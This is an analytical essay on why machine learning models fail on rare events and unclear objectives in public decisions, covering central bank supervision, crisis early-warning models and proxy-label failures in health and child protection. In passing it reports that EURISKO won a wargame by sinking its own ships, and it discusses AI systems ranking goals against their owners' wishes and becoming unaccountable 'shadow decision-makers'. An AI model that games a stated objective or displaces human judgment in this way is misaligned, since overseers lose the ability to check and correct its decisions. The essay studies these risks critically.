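# Machine learning models applied to rare events and unclear goals in public decisions: why they fail and how to test them before use

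## How a model comes to be used where it has little to go on

In machine learning, an algorithm builds a model by searching for the rule that best reproduces the outcomes of past cases, so nobody writes the rule by hand. Public bodies use such models to forecast floods, rank reports of child neglect, read medical scans and check banks' accounts. The models tend to do well where there are thousands of past cases and people agree on what a right answer looks like. Some public decisions, including a few of the gravest a government makes, lack both, and it is not obvious why anyone would use a model for them.

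### One supervisor, two tasks

A central bank might supervise one country's banks and insurers. Every month or quarter, it receives balance sheets, records of individual loans, and lists of the securities that insurers hold. Some of these filings contain mistakes, which the staff have to find. The central bank may also have to tell a finance minister, over a weekend in the middle of a panic, whether the state should rescue a large bank.

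Models for the first task already exist. *Applying artificial intelligence to support regulatory reporting management* (Benedetto, Crestini and colleagues, 2025) describes nine studies at Banca d'Italia, Italy's central bank, most of them already in daily use. One deals with insurers, which since 2016 have had to list their assets every quarter, each under an identification code that should stay the same. Sometimes a code changes by mistake, and the statistics then show a sale and a purchase that never happened. The model compares pairs of assets from adjacent quarters on features such as maturity date, market value and the wording of their descriptions, and estimates whether the two entries are the same asset. If they probably are but have different codes, it flags a likely error. In live use in 2022, about 60% of the cases it flagged were real errors. A data manager checks the results before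 anything goes back to the insurer.

The past filings are the model's training data, the cases from which the algorithm sets the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). In the technical sense, the model's "objective" is the quantity that training maximizes or minimizes, such as the number of wrongly classified pairs. In the ordinary sense, the objective is the purpose of the decision, which here is to produce clean statistics without taking too much staff time. For routine filings the two are nearly the same, and a false flag makes a little extra work for somebody.

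Another reason to use a model for this job is the volume of data. *Discovering new plausibility checks for supervisory data* (Romano, Martinez-Heras et al., 2021) puts the number of variables that a euro area bank might report for a single period at around three million. No expert can think through all the ways so many figures might depend on one another.

*On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) draws on a database of crises which shows that a typical member of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, has a systemic financial crisis in one year out of 43. That figure, about 2.3%, is the base rate, the share of all cases in which the event occurs. A model that forecast "no crisis" every year would be right almost 98% of the time but useless, because it would miss every crisis.

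Financial supervisors distinguish microprudential supervision, the routine oversight of individual financial firms, from macroprudential policy, which aims to keep the financial system as a whole stable. Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada argue that machine learning generally helps with microprudential work, because data are ample, the rules hardly change in the time a decision takes and mistakes do little harm. Macroprudential events are rare, often unique and quickly become political. The two kinds of work differ in purpose, so a decision about one firm can belong to either. For example, a supervisor deciding whether to query a large bank's filing is doing microprudential work, but the decision whether to let the same bank fail is macroprudential because the failure would affect everybody else.

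### Extrapolation and distribution shift

Interpolation means filling in between known cases, while extrapolation means using a model on cases unlike those in its training data. In *When AI becomes a central banker and supervisor*, Danielsson (2024) rates AI systems highly at interpolation, even when each case has many features. He rates them poorly at extrapolation because they lack a causal account of what produces the outcomes. A fitted model returns a number for any input in the right format, whether ten thousand past cases resemble that input or none do, so users can't tell from the number alone that the model is extrapolating.

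A single odd case is one thing. Often the whole stream of cases has moved, and the term for this is distribution shift: a difference between the cases in the training data and those the model meets in use. Write *x* for the inputs and *y* for the outcome. The training data follow some joint distribution, which one can split in two ways:

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*y* | *x*) P(*x*) = P(*x* | *y*) P(*y*)

Here P(*y* | *x*) is the probability of an outcome given the inputs, and P(*x* | *y*) is the distribution of the inputs given the outcome. Three of these terms can change between training and use.

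A model can fail when the distribution of its inputs, P(*x*), changes. Benedetto and colleagues report that Banca d'Italia used a model to pick out relevant notices from those the Italian stock exchange publishes. Two years after the model went into service, the exchange changed the format of its notices and the model performed much worse, even though what made a notice relevant had not changed. The bank did not repair the model, because the exchange's website had begun to offer enough structured information for simple fixed rules to identify relevant notices.

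**The frequency of outcomes, P(*y*).** Suppose a lender trains a model in calm years, when 1 loan in 100 defaults, and one pattern of warning signs is ten times as common among defaulters as among other borrowers. For a borrower with that pattern, the odds of default are 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%. Then a recession comes and 5 loans in 100 default, but the pattern is still ten times as common among defaulters. The odds are now 50 to 95, a probability of about 34%. The model still returns 9%, which is too low by a factor of nearly four, even though every borrower resembles borrowers in the training data and the inputs therefore require no extrapolation.

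**The relation between inputs and outcomes, P(*y* | *x*), can change.** The standard case is the Phillips curve, an observed pattern in which unemployment was low when inflation was high. Governments tried to exploit it by accepting more inflation in return for more jobs. Firms and workers then changed how they set prices and wages, and the pattern broke down, leaving higher inflation without the extra jobs. This is the hardest of the three changes to guard against, because the inputs may look familiar and the policy itself can cause the change.

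Real changes usually affect both the data and the relationships within it. At the end of 2018, reporting for euro area banks changed to follow IFRS 9, a new accounting standard, which altered both the figures in a filing and how some of them related to others. Romano and colleagues excluded all filings from before the change because they would have biased the models. That left three quarters of 2019, two for training and one for evaluation. So even the task with three million variables can run short of usable history, though new filings arrive every three months, while new data on crises can take decades.

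### From routine success to overreliance

Danielsson and Uthemann describe how a supervisor could come to use a model in a financial panic without anyone ever having to decide outright to do so. The model starts on simple, repetitive and safe tasks, where it does as well as the staff at much lower cost, which pleases senior management. People check its advice at first, but after finding it right many times they come to accept it and give the model harder tasks. As the tasks become more serious, the relevant events become rarer and more of each answer is extrapolation. The answers still have the same form and sound as confident as the ones that led people to trust the model. In his 2024 slides, Danielsson writes that people come to trust the model for its routine work, and it ends up extrapolating "to areas where data is scarce and objectives unclear".

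It is a mistake to treat a model's record on one task as evidence of how it will do on a very different one. A long record of correctly flagging bank filings is good evidence that the next flag will be correct, but it is no evidence of how the model will perform in a bank run. CSFI's *It's Still Not Magic* (2026), a report on AI risk in finance, notes that "mostly right" may be good enough for some tasks and dangerous for others. A good record on tasks that tolerate some errors does not show whether the next task will tolerate them too.

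Danielsson and Uthemann argue in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* (2025) that competition will erode the usual promises to keep a model to minor tasks or a person in charge of every decision, since a firm that uses AI more freely gains an edge over one that holds back. This is persuasive for private banks but less so for their supervisors. Danielsson himself observes in his teaching slides from August 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*, that supervisors face no equivalent pressure and that procurement rules and old habits slow the authorities down. For supervisors, the remaining pressures are the cost saving and a subtler effect described in the 2024 slides. A model that only gives advice can present it in a way that is hard to reject, and so become a "shadow decision-maker" while a human still signs.

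The first steps of this route are easy to find in the record. Banca d'Italia sums up its own approach as "start small, get results, invest in skills and IT resources, then scale up". But it has scaled up by adding data-management tasks of much the same kind, each with its own trial and its own weighing of costs and benefits, and staff still make the decisions. The risky step is moving to a different kind of task, and the Italian experience contains no example of it. Danielsson and Uthemann offer as precedents computers that land aeroplanes, perform surgery and drive cars, but these don't quite fit either, because people came to trust the machines on the same tasks the machines had already been doing. The route is best read as a plausible warning. Whether people check a model less as its record lengthens is a question for experiments, which bear on the decision to approve, restrict or refuse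 a model.

In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2024), Danielsson and Uthemann use the finance term "wrong-way risk" to say that AI is least reliable when the decision matters most. In finance, the term means an exposure that grows as a loss on it becomes more likely, as when a bank buys protection against a crash from a firm that the crash would ruin. Danielsson and Uthemann compare how AI comes to be used for such decisions to the Peter principle, the idea that organisations promote people until they reach a job they cannot do.

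Rarity is only one of several causes of this pattern. Danielsson (2025) points out in *AI and financial stability* that observed data come mostly from the centre of the distribution of outcomes and hardly at all from its tails. Financial crises all involve heavy borrowing, a rush into safe and liquid assets, and opacity about who owes what to whom, but the channel through which these do damage is new each time, partly because supervisors have closed the previous one. Before 2008 the channel was subprime mortgages packed into structured products, of which the banks kept the safest and the riskiest slices. No one knew until afterwards that these were the figures to watch. Much of the data had never existed in usable form, and the law prevented the pooling of some that did. Datasets also can't show how the politicians, bank chiefs and central bankers in office during the next crisis will react.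 Policymakers like to keep their intentions ambiguous, and may not know themselves what they would do.

Better algorithms alone do not answer this argument, because it is about what the records contain, but the argument has limits. Danielsson and Uthemann conclude that AI "will not be very helpful in predicting and preventing crises", but they also cite studies in which machine learning gave more precise warnings of crises, with the caveat that the advantage may not carry over to unprecedented ones. A model's usefulness depends on how much the next crisis shares with earlier ones. The model has something to learn from if the weaknesses common to crises show up early in credit and prices, but very little if the next crisis develops mainly through a channel particular to it. Danielsson and Uthemann acknowledge that people struggle with the same task.

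### Two faults that make each other worse

Scarce data and unclear objectives often occur together, but they are separate problems that need separate remedies. In winding up a small failed bank, the problem is mainly scarce data. Danielsson's 2024 slides rate the data for this task as limited and the objective as clear. A supervisor might reasonably respond by looking for more cases abroad or settling for a simpler model. In checking filings, the objective can be unclear even when data is plentiful. More filings would not settle how many needless queries one caught error is worth, because that depends on what the supervisor wants.

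With filings, though, people soon notice a bad answer. If the team has trained its model to catch every error, it will raise many false alarms in the next reporting round. Benedetto and colleagues warn that banks become desensitised when they receive too many alerts. Somebody complains, and the team changes what the model is trained to catch.

Suppose a team trains a model to advise on bank rescues and gives it the goal of keeping large banks from failing. Macroprudential goals are usually no more precise than this; according to Danielsson and Uthemann, they are hard to define except at the highest levels of abstraction. Suppose also that the rescued banks mostly survived in the few past cases. The model then learns to recommend rescue and scores well, but the score leaves out the cost to taxpayers and the fact that other banks learn they can gamble at the state's expense. A thousand rescues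 would expose these omissions, but with only one in a generation, and no way to know what would have happened had the state refused, nobody discovers that the goal was badly stated.

Unclear goals also reduce the number of comparable cases. Past rescues took place under different laws and governments and for different ends, and in the worst of them political leaders took charge and decided the aims as they went along. In 1992 Sweden split its troubled banks into good and bad parts, a solution that Danielsson and Uthemann count among the inventions of crisis management. A dataset that lists such episodes side by side wrongly treats them as repeated trials of one decision, so it contains even fewer comparable cases than it appears to. Danielsson and Uthemann consider the worst case, for people and machines alike, to be an objective that is unknown beforehand and that nobody can learn from experience.

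A reviewer who wants to find these faults before anyone relies on the model should first assess the task, using Danielsson and Uthemann's six criteria, then establish the purpose of the decision and count the events a model could learn from. Testing the model itself is worthwhile only after these steps. The tests should cover inputs outside its training data, changed relationships in the data, crises it has not seen, and whether it can decline cases it should not answer. The decision to approve, restrict or refuse the model comes last.

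## Six questions to ask about the task before testing a model

Danielsson and Uthemann's six criteria concern the task, not the model's accuracy, so a reviewer can apply them before anyone has built a model. The reviewer can work from a description of the decision and conversations with the people who make it now.

### What each answer tells a reviewer

The first question is whether there are enough past cases to train the model and withhold some for a test. If there are too few, the model will be hard to train and just as hard to check. The answer depends on how many records show the decision in question and how it turned out. This number is easy to overestimate because authorities own a great deal of data, including past compliance decisions, trading volumes, bank balance sheets and the text of the rulebook.

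Danielsson and Uthemann call the second criterion mutability, meaning how far the rules can change while officials are still deciding. Someone checking this quarter's filings can treat capital rules as fixed if the government revises them only every few years. In a crisis, the government may change them over a weekend. The legal scholar Katharina Pistor, whom Danielsson and Uthemann cite, found that politicians and courts will accept suspending a law that blocks the most effective response. A model trained under the old rules may then exclude an option that parliament is about to make legal.

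The reviewer also needs to know whether the objectives are clear enough to give to a model. In the 1980s a program called EURISKO beat its human opponents in a naval wargame by sinking its own slowest ships, which kept the rest of the fleet manoeuvrable. Nobody had told it not to do this, and a human admiral would have known without being told. If the objectives are unclear, someone has to put the purpose into a testable form before the review continues, so that the reviewer can compare what the model did with what the authority wanted.

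One official, a committee or many institutions may have the authority to decide. One official can give the model instructions and judge its advice against them. A severe crisis brings together ministers, several regulators, judges, the affected firms and sometimes foreign governments. They tell one another things that had been confidential or that nobody had put into words, and a model cannot access that knowledge unless someone records it.

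The person who makes a decision isn't always the one held responsible for the result, so responsibility is a separate question. An authority can retrain or dismiss an official who errs, and a bank can go to court and demand the official's reasons. Danielsson and Uthemann expect problems with both when a model decides. The model may be unable to produce reasons for its decisions, and since an authority would use one model where it now has many supervisors, a single fault would recur in every decision. People also don't have much reason to look for mistakes if nobody is held responsible for them.

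The last question is how much damage a mistake can do. The authority can learn from the model's errors in use if the damage is small and reversible, but it has to find them beforehand if the damage is severe. It may already know from answering the question about data that it has too few cases to do that.

Danielsson and Uthemann rate seven groups of tasks in this way. The table rewords their ratings for four of them.

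| | Routine oversight of firms; routine forecasting | Failure of a small bank | Failure of a large bank | Global crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Plenty | Some, but not much | Few cases | Almost none, or none |
| Can the rules change? | Hardly | In part | Completely | Completely |
| Objectives | Mostly clear | Clear | Many-sided | Many-sided and in conflict |
| Who decides | One authority | Usually one authority | Several | Several, in more than one country |
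| Who is responsible | Clear | Mostly clear | Often unclear | Unclear even afterwards |
| Harm from a mistake | Moderate | Moderate | Severe | Very severe |

The six criteria do not all measure the same thing, although the answers worsen more or less together across these four columns. Two of the remaining ratings show the difference. Danielsson and Uthemann call the data limited both for crime and terrorism and for attacks by hostile states. But for crime and terrorism the rules hardly change and mistakes do moderate harm, while for state attacks the rules can change completely and the harm is very severe, so a reviewer who looked only at the data would treat the two alike.

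### Scoring a new task: which banks to inspect

Suppose an authority oversees 120 banks, can inspect 30 on site each year, and wants a model to rank all 120 by how much they need a visit. Danielsson and Uthemann do not rate this task.

The data for this task are better described as limited, though two competent reviewers could immediately disagree about that. Ten years of quarterly filings from 120 banks make 4,800 filings, which looks like plenty, but the model has to predict serious findings. If only 20 of the 300 past inspections produced one, there are only 20 such cases to learn from. They also come only from banks that inspectors chose to visit, so nobody knows what inspectors would have found at the others.

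The rules will hardly change during a year's inspections, and both reviewers would agree on that, but they may well disagree about the objective. If it is to find as many breaches as possible, the model should send inspectors to small banks with careless paperwork. If it is to prevent the most harm, it should send them to large banks with fewer faults and much more at stake. The head of supervision has to choose the objective, because collecting more filings can't settle the question.

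One authority decides, at least for banks that operate in a single country. The head of supervision signs the inspection plan, but a strict reviewer would call responsibility only partly clear until someone has the duty of looking at the banks just below the cutoff. If a bank that the model had ranked 31st, one place too low for inspection, then failed, nobody would have decided against inspecting it.

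An unnecessary visit wastes some staff time, but missing a necessary one does moderate harm if the bank is small and severe harm if it is large. Reviewers who disagree about the consequences may therefore be thinking of banks of different sizes. The authority could settle the disagreement by inspecting the largest banks every year, whatever the model's ranking, and using the model only for the rest. The model's task would then have limited data and moderate harm, much like the failure of a small bank in the table. Scoring a task is often most useful for showing how to redefine it in this way.

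### What financial authorities use AI for now

Most of the uses that central banks report are at the routine end of the scale. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, lists uses in data analysis, research, economic forecasting, payments, supervision and banknote production in *Governance of AI adoption in central banks* (2025). *Governance and implementation of artificial intelligence in central banks* (Araujo, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 survey in which central banks were trying generative AI, which produces text or code, for finding information, programming and analysing data. Many had only just begun.

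Central banks' use of AI has grown since. BIS's *Data science in central banking* (2026) describes activities that by March 2026 included economic and monetary analysis, statistics, supervision and the oversight of payments. Economics departments in Central Banking's *Economics Benchmarks 2026 report* (2026) rated AI's impact on their work at an average of three out of five, nearly 50% higher than in 2023 and 2024. Cova's *AI readiness in central banks* (2026) links central banks' interest in AI to its potential across many of their activities.

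A think tank, the Official Monetary and Financial Institutions Forum, found less AI activity in a group of ten central banks that together manage about $6.5 trillion. According to finews.asia's *Limited AI Use at Major Central Banks*, more than 60% of respondents said AI did not yet support their core operations, and those using it mostly did so to summarise data or scan markets. The group is too small for the percentage to mean much. NDTV's *World's Central Banks Are Wary Of AI, Struggling To Quit The Dollar* reports that the institutions furthest along with AI were the most cautious about its risks.

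Finding documents, writing code and summarising data are routine tasks, since their purpose is clear and a careful reader can easily catch most errors. Routine forecasting is already in the table's first column. "Supervision" is harder to place because it covers both checking a filing and closing a large bank. Surveys group uses by function, but the criteria apply to particular decisions, so an authority can't tell from a survey's list how risky its own use is. None of the uses listed here is explicitly about rescuing a bank or managing a crisis.

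A November 2026 headline in Central Banking, *AI ‘toys’ must be properly embedded, supervisors say* (2026), suggests that supervisors want AI tools to become part of ordinary procedure. Once that happens, questions about authority and responsibility become more urgent, even if the task has not changed.

### Weak points in the criteria

Danielsson and Uthemann give no numerical thresholds for "ample" data or "severe" harm, and no rule for reaching a verdict when the six answers conflict. In the inspection example, the same archive gave counts of 4,800 and 20, depending on what was counted. An authority can narrow such gaps by writing down, before anyone scores the task, what it will count and what total it would consider too low.

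A task also gets the same rating whatever model someone proposes for it. Twenty past cases might be barely enough for a model with two indicators, but they would be far too few for a neural network with thousands of parameters. The criteria don't compare the model with an official either. People struggle with crises too, so a poor score shows that the task is hard but not whether an official would do it better.

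Mutability, as Danielsson and Uthemann use the term, covers changes in the rules but not changes in how people behave. They rightly rate the rules for fraud detection as very stable, but fraudsters keep changing their methods. Danielsson and Uthemann also observe that hostile agents use AI to hide what they do and to find new openings. The patterns a model has learned can therefore go out of date even if the rules stay the same, so a reviewer should ask how the people under observation will behave as well as whether the rules will change.

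The criteria may also be out of date. They come from 2023 and 2024, when Danielsson and Uthemann described AI as matching patterns without understanding them as people do, and as poor at extrapolation, intuition and nuance. In slides from December 2025, Danielsson still held that AI is not good at intuition, by which he means finding a helpful analogy in a seemingly unrelated field. Yet the slides open with a Google system that spent two days on a "superbug" problem that Imperial College had worked on for years. It gave five hypotheses, all valid and one new. This example casts some doubt on the general claim about intuition, though it doesn't show how AI would perform in a bank run.

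Language models might improve the answer to the question about data, and perhaps the one about changing rules, if they can bring in useful knowledge from outside an authority's own records. The answers about authority and responsibility depend mainly on institutions, so better AI alone would not change them. A wrong decision on a large bank would also still do as much damage as before.

### Why Danielsson and Uthemann do not rely on a ban

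An authority could forbid AI for everything in the table's last two columns. Danielsson and Uthemann expect such caution to give way, because trust and cost savings would let AI spread by stealth. Danielsson warns of "shadow AI", where staff use ChatGPT or Claude without permission, upload confidential data and get unvetted advice. He thinks no employer can prevent this entirely and that any ban needs a governance framework alongside it. An official preparing for a rescue meeting at midnight could consult a chatbot even if the authority had never adopted one.

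A milder rule would let AI advise and leave decisions to people. Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that this changes much, because advice can be hard to distinguish from a decision. A model that recommends a course of action has already selected which options to compare, and an official in a hurry sees little of what it left out. Asking the model for its reasons is of limited help, since Danielsson considers such explanations partial and often incorrect. Once the staff have stopped doing the analysis themselves, the official may have nothing to check the advice against, and the authority can't switch the model off without leaving part of its work undone.

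This argument seems stronger for middling decisions than for the gravest ones. A supervisor who approves forty recommendations in a morning does so alone, while a bank rescue involves many people with different information and interests, any of whom can object. That protection weakens if they have all consulted the same system. Danielsson and Uthemann expect authorities and private firms to buy from the same few vendors, whose products would give them all the same view of the financial system and the same blind spots. They advise authorities to use different systems from the firms they regulate and to consult several vendors on important questions.

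### The later case for official AI systems

By 2025, Danielsson and Uthemann were urging authorities to develop their own AI systems, mainly because of the speed of AI in private firms. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (CCAF, 2026), a Cambridge survey, describes AI in these firms as "no longer a peripheral experiment".

Danielsson and Uthemann set out the danger in a game-theoretic model. Each investor either runs or stays. Running pays nothing; staying costs *c* and brings in *b* if there is no crisis. A crisis occurs when the share of investors who run exceeds the system's resilience, θ. AI investors, a share μ of the total, always get out if they try, while human investors succeed only with probability *p*. A run then happens whenever resilience is below the threshold

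θ* = (*c*/*b*) × [(1 − μ)*p* + μ]

If *c*/*b* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.6, the threshold is 0.30 with no AI in the market and 0.40 when AI makes up half of it. A system with a resilience of 0.35 would withstand the human investors but not the mixed group. The model gives a reason to expect faster and more frequent runs, but all its players are investors, so it does not test whether an official AI system would help.

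In a 2025 article for the Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics, Danielsson and Uthemann want supervisors and financial stability divisions to take charge of AI, rather than IT or innovation teams. They are less sure how authorities should obtain the systems. Foreign commercial products might leak confidential data, and a high-performing private system costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more, so they think most authorities couldn't build an equivalent in-house. As a compromise, they suggest working with vendors in the authority's own country. They also favour federated learning, in which each authority trains a model on its own data and shares only the resulting parameters. They consider it practically impossible to recover individual records from these parameters. That is too confident, because large models can memorise parts of their training data, but the method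 exposes less than pooling the records would.

An official system could also query banks' systems directly. Danielsson and Uthemann imagine it collecting each system's response to a proposed intervention, adding up the responses, sending the total back and repeating the query. They think AI could do this faster and over more rounds than a comparable exercise the Bank of England ran in 2024. This might ease the shortage of data by producing evidence about reactions that is missing from existing records, although a bank's system might act differently with real money at stake.

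Another of their proposals conflicts with the six criteria less than it appears to. They want central banks to set up facilities that release money automatically in a crisis, when a committee would be too slow, even though they rate severe market turmoil as badly on the criteria as the failure of a large bank. But the facility would not have to learn what to do. People would choose and announce the trigger beforehand, such as a fall in prices of a given size, so the rule and the immediate objective would be settled before the crisis began. The difficulty would then be choosing the trigger. Danielsson acknowledges that a poorly designed one would let firms game it and take more risk because they expect help.

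## Stating what the decision is for, and testing whether the model pursues it

An authority needs to decide what emergency lending should achieve before it can choose a good trigger for it. Training a model requires the same decision, because the algorithm will maximize or minimize some quantity whether or not anyone has chosen it carefully. If the authority doesn't choose the quantity, the developers will, and they tend to use whatever is in the records.

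### Four ways an objective can be unclear

An objective may be too abstract to score. "Ensure financial stability" gives no way to tell whether a past decision was right. "Keep large banks from failing" sounds more concrete but leaves out the costs of rescuing them. An authority can do better by naming results an outsider could observe, for example that card payments keep working and depositors can access their money the next day. Any such list will be incomplete, but people can argue about what is missing.

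Even a concrete objective can have parts that conflict. Supervisors want banks to lend freely and to keep enough capital to absorb losses, but past some point more of one means less of the other. Danielsson and Uthemann worry that an AI system with several goals, such as making a profit, respecting the spirit of the law and behaving ethically, may rank them in a way its owners would reject. They think this is most likely when the instructions are abstract and the training data doesn't cover the circumstances.

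In a crisis, the objective can change while officials are still responding. When Credit Suisse was close to failure in March 2023, the Swiss government used emergency powers to let UBS take it over without a vote by either bank's shareholders. Danielsson and Uthemann observe that resolving a crisis can also mean ignoring goals the authorities had pursued until then, or valuing them differently. Officials could deal with this by setting the goals during the crisis and using the model only to work out how to reach them, which Danielsson and Uthemann consider possible.

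The last kind of unclear objective is easy to overlook because everybody agrees on the purpose. A child protection agency wants to prevent serious harm to children, but its files mostly record telephone reports, visits and court orders. The model therefore has to learn from a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the outcome that matters.

### How bad is a missed crisis?

Early warning models for financial crises illustrate a simple conflict between two goals, catching crises and avoiding false alarms. The models estimate the chance of a crisis within a stated future period, which is 5 to 12 quarters ahead in Beutel, List and von Schweinitz (2018), *An evaluation of early warning models for systemic banking crises*. The user picks a threshold, and the model gives a warning whenever its estimate is higher. Lowering the threshold catches more crises but causes more false alarms. A missed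 crisis can be very costly for taxpayers, while a false alarm can lead to needless regulation.

The usual way to combine the two errors is a loss, in which *m* is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how much the user minds missing a crisis:

L = *m* × (share of crises missed) + (1 − *m*) × (false alarm rate)

The false alarm rate is the share of cases without a crisis for which the model gives a warning. Somebody with no model at all could always warn, which misses nothing and has a loss of 1 − *m*, or never warn, which has a loss of *m*. A model is worth having only if it beats the better of these two habits. Relative usefulness measures by how much it does so:

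U = 1 − L / min(*m*, 1 − *m*)

A perfect model scores 1, a model no better than the best fixed habit scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

A hypothetical model misses 20% of crises and has a false alarm rate of 18%. At *m* = 0.5, its loss is 0.19 and its usefulness is 0.62, which looks good. At *m* = 0.9, the same model on the same data has a loss of 0.198, but always warning would have a loss of only 0.1, so the model's usefulness is −0.98. An official who puts that much weight on missed crises would do better to ignore the model and warn every year.

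Moving the threshold helps. A lower threshold might, for example, cut the share of crises missed to 2% but raise the false alarm rate to 60%.

| | Usefulness at *m* = 0.5 | Usefulness at *m* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold: 20% missed, 18% false alarms | 0.62 | −0.98 |
| Lower threshold: 2% missed, 60% false alarms | 0.38 | 0.22 |

The model is now of some use to the worried official, but nobody could have chosen between the two thresholds without first choosing *m*.

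Beutel and colleagues set *m* to 0.5 for their main results, as is standard, and describe this as weighting the two types of error equally. But the weights apply to the share of warning years missed and the share of quiet years falsely flagged, and there are far more quiet years. If one year in 43 calls for a warning, missing a single crisis counts as much as 42 needless annual warnings at *m* = 0.5, and as much as 378 at *m* = 0.9. Whether 42 is too many depends on what happens after a warning. A false alarm does almost no harm if it leads to a confidential memo, but it is very expensive if every bank in the country has to raise capital. The people who will act on the warning should therefore choose *m*, and one model may need different values for different actions.

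### When the records hold only a proxy

When an event is rare, developers tend to train models on a proxy for it. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) criticise the use of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting their futures. In one of their illustrations, a fictional American state licenses teenage drivers according to their predicted risk of an accident. Accidents are too rare to learn from easily, so the developers train the model on speeding violations, and the model improves safety much less than they expected.

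A real example is ImpactPro, a tool from the health company Optum that helps decide which patients should join a programme of extra care. The programme was for patients with high health needs, but the tool predicted health costs, according to a 2019 analysis by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, cited by Wang and colleagues. The tool used a year of insurance claims, without information on race, to predict each patient's costs for the following year. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified automatically, and doctors received a prompt to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

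The tool predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, so a validator who checked only the cost predictions would have found little wrong. But Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so at any given score, Black patients were sicker. Possible reasons for their lower costs include difficulty in reaching care and lower trust in doctors. The researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until those on either side were equally healthy. The Black share of the patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

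To see how much the choice of outcome mattered, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on two thirds of their data, each to predict a different outcome, and tested them on the remaining third.

| Outcome the model learned to predict | Share of all costs in its top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in its top 3% | Black patients in its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
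| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models predicted all the outcomes reasonably well, and their predictions were highly correlated. Yet the share of Black patients in the top group nearly doubled from the first model to the last. A reviewer comparing two rankings should therefore check who falls above the cutoff, because rankings that are highly correlated overall can still differ greatly there.

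Human review did little to correct the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients had been picked at random within each band of scores. Changing the outcome label (the recorded result that a model learns to predict) helped much more. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Using a label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

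A child protection model in Illinois failed differently. The state's Department of Children and Family Services paid $366,000 for Rapid Safety Feedback, a programme from the nonprofit Eckerd Connects and its partner Mindshare Technology. According to Jackson and Marx (2017), in *Data mining program designed to predict child abuse proves unreliable, DCFS says*, the programme gave each child named in an abuse allegation a score from 1 to 100, which the department described as the risk of death or severe injury in the next two years. Route Fifty's *Illinois drops predictive analytics for at-risk children* (2017) reports that 4,100 children received a probability of 90% or more. Taken literally, these scores meant that at least 3,690 of those children would be expected to die or suffer severe injury within two years.

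Eckerd Connects replied that a score measured how closely a case matched past cases of death or severe maltreatment, not how likely the child was to come to harm. It added that the 4,100 cases were less than 3% of more than 150,000, and that 369 were in the highest group. A close match can still carry a low risk. Suppose that 90 of 100 children who came to grave harm fit a certain pattern, but so did 4,000 children who did not. The risk for a new child who fits the pattern would be 90 in 4,090, or about 2%.

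The Illinois DCFS inspector general's *OIG Annual Report 2018* (2018) describes private agencies that had to accept families even when the score gave a 99% probability of death or serious injury. The inspector general thought that such a figure should at least have made somebody ask whether the case belonged in court. Nobody withdrew the number, even though apparently nobody took it literally. Comparing the scores with the number of children seriously harmed in earlier years would have exposed the error before any caseworker saw a score.

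It is harder to say whether the model also ranked children poorly. The department's director ended the contract in 2017, saying the model "(wasn't) predicting any of the bad cases", as quoted in The Chronicle of Social Change. Eckerd Connects stood by the model and blamed errors in the state's data. The model also came from Florida, where the mix of cases may have been different.

### What one outcome leaves out

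A label can be accurate and still cover only part of what the decision-makers care about. If researchers score judges and a model on one outcome, such as whether defendants return to court, the model may score better only because the judges were also pursuing other goals. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of New York City bail hearings by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, calls this omitted-payoff bias. To test for it, the researchers checked whether following their model would have made violent crime or racial disparities worse, and found that it could have reduced both. A reviewer can do the same by listing the decision's goals and scoring the model on each, including those it was not trained on.

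Wang and colleagues doubt that such repairs are enough. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible cases of what they call predictive optimization, and studied eight influential ones. The table lists four of these eight and adds an example for each of when the proxy would mislead.

| Tool | What the decision is about | What the model predicts | Where the two part |
|---|---|---|---|
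| COMPAS | Risk of releasing a defendant before trial | Re-arrest within two years, or missing a court date | A crime the police never solve |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Child maltreatment | Foster care, or several reports, within two years | A child harmed in a family nobody reports |
| Upstart | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary | A badly paid borrower who always repays |
| Velogica | Life insurance risk | Death, or a lapsed policy | A healthy customer who stops paying |

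Poor proxies are one of seven flaws for which Wang and colleagues found at least partial evidence in all eight tools. Another is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. For example, setting higher bail for a defendant rated high-risk can itself make reoffending more likely. Similarly, the bank most likely to fail may be beyond help, and an inspection might do more good at a bank at moderate risk. Wang and colleagues conclude that authorities should treat these tools as illegitimate unless the developer can show how they avoid the flaws.

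Wang and colleagues also respond to two earlier defences of prediction. Johnson and Zhang argue that the bureaucratic rules a model would replace are often worse, because officials seldom state their goals precisely or test whether the rules work, and interest groups get their favourite categories added. Wang and colleagues answer that officials could test their rules if they chose to, and that simple formulas are often as accurate as machine learning. Kleinberg and colleagues argued in 2015 that some decisions need only a prediction, such as whether to carry an umbrella, which depends on the chance of rain and doesn't affect the weather. Wang and colleagues reply that they have found no policy problem like this.

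The critique is more convincing as an argument that developers should bear the burden of proof than as a verdict on every model. The eight tools it examines were among the most consequential, so they are not a random sample. Wang and colleagues also hold that redesign cannot easily remove the flaws, yet in the ImpactPro case a new label removed most of the measured bias. Their definition covers only decisions about individual people, not about banks, but the problem with proxies is the same for both. Reviewers who want developers to prove their case can use the 27 questions in their newsletter article *AI cannot predict the future*.

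### When a model learns a different goal from the same cases

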